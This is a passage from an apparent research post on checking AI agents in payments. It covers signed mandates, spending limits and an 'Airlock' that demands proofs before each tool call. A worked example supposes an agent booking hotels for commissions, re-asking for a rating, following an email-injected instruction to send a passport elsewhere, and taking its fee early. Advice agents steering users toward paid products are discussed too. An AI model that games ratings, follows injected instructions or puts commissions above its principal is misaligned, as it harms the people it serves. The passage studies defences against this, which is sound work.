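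B also has no access to A's activations. A's operator could use the methods for proving which model ran to prove the probe's score, but the score would still be only a statistical sign of deception. The score might be low for an agent fooled by instructions injected in an email, because that agent isn't trying to deceive anyone.

### What "intent" means in payments

Several payment systems use the word "intent" for something that agents can prove. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent both use signed *mandates*, which Ghosh describes as recording who authorised a purchase, under which constraints and until when. An early version of AP2 called one of them an "Intent Mandate". The intent is the user's, and the mandate records only the part of it that the user has stated as terms and signed.

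Suppose Alice signs a mandate that lets her agent spend up to $150 on running shoes in her size before Friday. A shop can check her signature, the price and the date. It can't learn from the mandate why the agent chose that shop. If another shop sells the same shoes for $90 and the agent pays $149 because its operator receives a commission, the purchase still meets every term of the mandate.

The mandate also doesn't prove that Alice understood what she signed. She may have overlooked that it allows the purchase of shoes she can't return. The mandate does give Alice, her bank and the shop a common record to use in a dispute. Ghosh's comparison of protocols found that such records are useful for catching false claims of permission.

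Ghosh uses "intent" in yet another sense, for the part of a PCM message that gives the type of request and its details, such as a refund of 12000 cents on order 81. A valid signature on this field shows what A is asking for, but not why.

### Limiting what an agent can do

B needs to know less about A's intentions if A can do less harm. Suppose B thinks the chance that A is dishonest or misled is between 0.1% and 5%. If A has access to an account with $50,000, the expected loss could be from $50 to $2,500, so B would want to know much more about A. If a program limits A's total refunds to $200, the expected loss is at most $10, so B can accept the uncertainty.

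PCM's grants work on this principle, and *Proof-Carrying Contracts* applies it to a whole task. In its main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The contract limits spending to €2,000 including fees, requires every hotel to be rated at least 7 out of 10, and allows the agent to send the passport only to the consulate. The agency receives €300 when the bookings are complete and the consulate has granted the visa. If the consulate refuses the visa, or 30 days pass first, the family gets the €300 back.

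The agency's agent runs inside a program called the Airlock, which holds the passport and the €300. The agent can affect the outside world only through a fixed set of tools. With each tool call, it has to supply a proof that the contract will still hold whatever the tool returns. The Airlock works out for itself what the agent has to prove, checks the proof and only then makes the call.

| What the agent tries | Why | What happens |
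|---|---|---|
| Book Hotel Belvedere, which has no rating | The hotel pays the agency a commission | The Airlock rejects the call |
| Request a rating for the Belvedere, then request it again | It still wants the commission | The rating is 5 both times |
| Book Hotel Aurora, rated 8, for €900 | The family needs a hotel | The booking goes through |
| Send the passport to an address from an email | The email contains an injected instruction | The Airlock rejects the call |
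| Collect the €300 before the visa arrives | The agency wants its money early | The Airlock rejects the call |
| Collect the €300 after the visa and all bookings | The work is complete | The Airlock pays the agency |

A model with a fixed prompt produces the ratings, and the Airlock records each one so that repeating the question doesn't change the answer. The Airlock blocks a bad action because the agent can't prove that the action keeps to the contract. This holds whether the cause is greed or prompt injection, so the Airlock doesn't have to detect either.

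This also leaves the agent more freedom than a fixed list of permitted payments. The agent can spend €900 on one hotel and less on another, as long as it proves for each payment that the total will stay within €2,000.

The proofs are independent of the agent, but they depend on the Airlock's software and on correct descriptions of the tools. If a hotel can add a fee that the booking tool's description omits, the family may pay more than €2,000 even if every proof is valid. The agent also has to find the proofs. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* leaves it to later work to measure how often agents would do so in time and what resources they would need.

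The agent's aims still matter within the limits. If two hotels are both rated 8 and cost €700 and €900, the agent can book the more expensive one for the commission. The family could add a rule against this, but only if it thinks of the problem beforehand. A contract that requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates would allow a useless trip. A hotel could also write its description to get a higher rating from the model that rates hotels.

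Information can also leak without a tool call. If the agent runs on another company's model, the agent sends that company everything it reads, so the parties have to decide whether the company may see that information.

Binding agreements can also harm outsiders. Two sellers could use one to hold their agents to a high price without having to trust each other. A system that enforces contracts between agents therefore needs rules about which contracts it will accept.

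Limits work best when an agent can do harm only through an action that a program can block, so they don't help much if the agent's job is to give advice. Suppose Alice asks an agent which pension fund to choose, and it recommends one that pays the agent's operator a commission. The program has no harmful action to block, because the agent only writes a sentence and Alice chooses the fund herself. She would do better to find out who pays the agent and to ask a second adviser with no stake in her choice.
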